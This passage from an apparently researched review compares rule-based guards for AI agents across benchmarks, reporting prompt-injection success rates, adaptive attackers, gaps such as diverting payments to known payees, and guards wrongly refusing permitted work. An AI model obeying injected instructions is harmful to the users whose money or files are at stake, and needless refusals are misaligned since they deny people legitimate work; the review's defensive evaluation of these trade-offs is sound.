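The quality of a guard also depends on the model that runs the search. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, the average attack success rate ranged from 5.2% to 17.6% across guards from four search models. Each figure comes from one search per domain, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

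A second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, includes risks that need no attacker, such as an unsafe request from the user. On 240 unseen tasks, the guards cut unsafe behaviour without an attacker from 24.6% to 12.3%, and attack success from 17.2% to 5.8%. Li and colleagues then let an attacker revise its text after each failure, up to sixteen times per task, and its success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9%. These percentages match 3 and 5 successes in 28 tasks, so the test was probably too small to give a precise rate.

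On Agent Security Bench, Miculicich and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four agent models. Without a guard, average attack success rates ranged from 50% to 64%. But a simpler guard, which gave a language model the same information and asked it to judge compliance, also stopped every attack. VeriGuard's generated code interfered less with the agents' work. Agents guarded by it completed between 57% and 85% of their tasks while under attack, 12 to 23 percentage points more than with the judging model.

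For one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4, VeriGuard slightly lowered the task completion rate, from 89.0% with no guard to 85.1%. All these runs included an attack, so they do not show how often the guard disrupts tasks when there is no attack. Miculicich and colleagues also do not report keeping the cases used to test the guards separate from those used to build them.

### The cost in legitimate work

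AgentDojo, another benchmark, tests whether instructions hidden in what an agent reads can divert it, for instance into sending the user's money to an attacker. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings and compiled the policies with NOMOS. The table shows the results with and without the guard.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
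|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but those in office work and messaging are not. Most of the losses come from a rule that lets the agent act only on targets the user has named, such as a recipient or a web address. The banking version of the rule also accepts anyone who already appears in the account's history.

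This rule suits banking, because customers usually name the person they want to pay or have dealt with them before. In team messaging, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent finds the link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both. Loosening the rule would let some attacks through unless the guard had another way to tell the two links apart.

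The banking rule also has a gap, since it cannot stop an attack that diverts money to someone already in the account's history, which happened in 8 of 288 attacked runs. AgentDojo does not count these as successful attacks, because the attacker's own account receives nothing.

These tests are less independent than the customer-service ones. Yu and colleagues knew the attacks' targets when they wrote the policies, and several clauses cover exactly those targets. They also revised the banking policy after an early version interfered with ordinary tasks, so the 70.8% for banking is not a true held-out result.

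A fall in completed tasks shows that a guard interferes with an agent's work, but not which refusals were wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore took 109 calls from the customer-service benchmark that their rules would have refused, all from conversations that had succeeded without a guard. They asked a frontier language model to judge each call, and it considered 57 permissible. In 48 of these, the disagreement was over whether one "yes" could cover several changes. Yu and colleagues checked the other nine against the transcripts and found that six refusals were correct and three were wrong.

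All three wrong refusals came from the clause "basic economy flights cannot be modified". The airline uses the same tool to change a flight and to upgrade the cabin. The policy allows the upgrade, but the rule blocks both uses of the tool. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake. Under them, a permitted upgrade counts as a violation and refusing it counts as correct, so comparing the two sets of rules can't reveal the error.

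Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard's individual decisions on two access-control benchmarks. All of its decisions about access to hospital databases were correct. On web tasks restricted to certain users, it caught at least 99% of violations, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong.

How much a refusal disrupts an agent's work also depends on how the system handles it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks under attack when the system blocked the whole action, and 44.6% when it stopped only the offending tool call. The rate rose to 63.3% when the system also told the agent which policy it had violated, so that it could make a new plan. Almost no attacks succeeded under any of these options, so a good explanation can recover much of the lost work without weakening the guard.

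### New tools and new agent models

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a guard can work with unfamiliar tools. They searched for a harness on part of AgentDojo. On the held-out part, it cut the attack success rate from 27.4% to zero and raised task completion from 71.5% to 82.8%. They then applied the harness unchanged to AgentDyn, a benchmark with tools for shopping, software projects and daily life that the search had never used. No attacks succeeded, compared with 12.8% without a guard, and the agents completed 75.0% of tasks, up from 73.3%.

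Both benchmarks test attacks through hidden instructions, which are probably the easiest kind to guard against when the agent uses tools the guard was not built for, because the guard can still compare each action with what the user asked for. In a direct attack, the user asks for the harmful action, so the guard needs rules about what is harmful in that domain. For example, all five of Li and colleagues' finance harnesses track combinations of trades, but none of their telecom harnesses do. These results give no evidence that a finance harness would stop a direct attack on a telecom company.

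Whether a guard works with a different agent model is a separate question. Li and colleagues built a new harness for each model in their main experiments and ran new searches when they added a sixth, Nemotron 3 Ultra. They argue that a weaker model needs stricter checks. Their harnesses also often use a copy of the agent's own model as a judge, so switching models would change the guard's decisions.

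NOMOS has no such dependence, because its rules use only the proposed call and recorded facts. When Yu and colleagues reused the AgentDojo rules with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded and a harmful call ran in at most 1.4% of runs in any setting. AgentDojo's own measure of attack success was 10.5% for team messaging, but it counted calls that the agent attempted and the guard refused. It also missed harm in 9 of 560 office runs, where the agent deleted some of the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders but the attack did not reach its main goal.

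### Later events in a stream

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a stream of recorded actions and scored its decisions on each batch before giving it any of that batch's labels. The recordings are in random order, so later batches contain new cases but roughly the same mix of risks as earlier ones.

The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for allowing actions and one for refusing them. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of those decisions that were correct, with recall, the share of actions that should have received that decision and did. Wrong refusals therefore lower the score as much as wrong approvals do. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, a guard that refused everything would score about 0.33.

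The table compares VEPA's final scores with the best alternative in each test. The alternatives include guards that keep their rules in ordinary language.

| Test | VEPA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench-Safety | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ATBench | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Three benchmarks mixed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 10% of the labels wrong | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Mixed stream, twice as long | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The first two comparisons include only actions that VEPA's active rules decide, which might favour VEPA. By the last batch, the rules decided 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the benchmark. In another test, a language model decided the rest, and the combination still did better than the alternatives on the whole stream.

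VEPA's rules seem to make many more mistakes on new actions than the 5% limit on their estimated error rate suggests. They scored 0.76 on ATBench, where safe and unsafe actions are about equally common, so they probably got about one decision in four wrong. Part of the reason may be that the evidence for a rule overlaps with the cases that prompted it.

Corrupted labels may also make the active rules cover fewer actions. If 10% of labels are wrong, even a perfect rule will appear wrong about 10% of the time. It may become active early by luck, but with enough feedback its estimated error rate will exceed 5% and VEPA will deactivate it. The language model would then have to make more of the decisions.

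### The results side by side

| Study | What was new in the test | Main result | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Rounds of the same game | No illegal moves in ten runs of each of 145 games | No count of refused legal moves |
| Yu and colleagues, customer service | Conversations; a second agent model for the airline | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (airline) and from 30.8% to 6.9% (shop) | No significant loss of completed tasks; a few wrong refusals |
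| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo | A second agent model; the policies were written with the attacks in view | Attack success fell from 7.3–70.5% to 0–3.6% with the first model | 5 to 76 points fewer ordinary tasks |
| Mondl and colleagues | Recorded runs | Rules blocked 253 of 259 ordinary runs and 99 of 99 adversarial runs that attempted a change | No count of wrong refusals |
| Li and colleagues, three domains | Tasks and attacks, with the same domain and agent model | Attack success fell from 50.9% to 12.6% (direct) and from 40.4% to 7.4% (indirect) | 3.3 points fewer ordinary tasks |
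| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | Tools and tasks | Attack success fell from 12.8% to 0% | No loss of completed tasks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Later actions from the same benchmarks | F1 of 0.76 to 0.87 | Wrong refusals lower the score |
| Miculicich and colleagues | No separate test set described | No successful attacks; at least 99% of access violations caught | Up to 9% of refusals wrong on web tasks; no test of attack-free work on Agent Security Bench |
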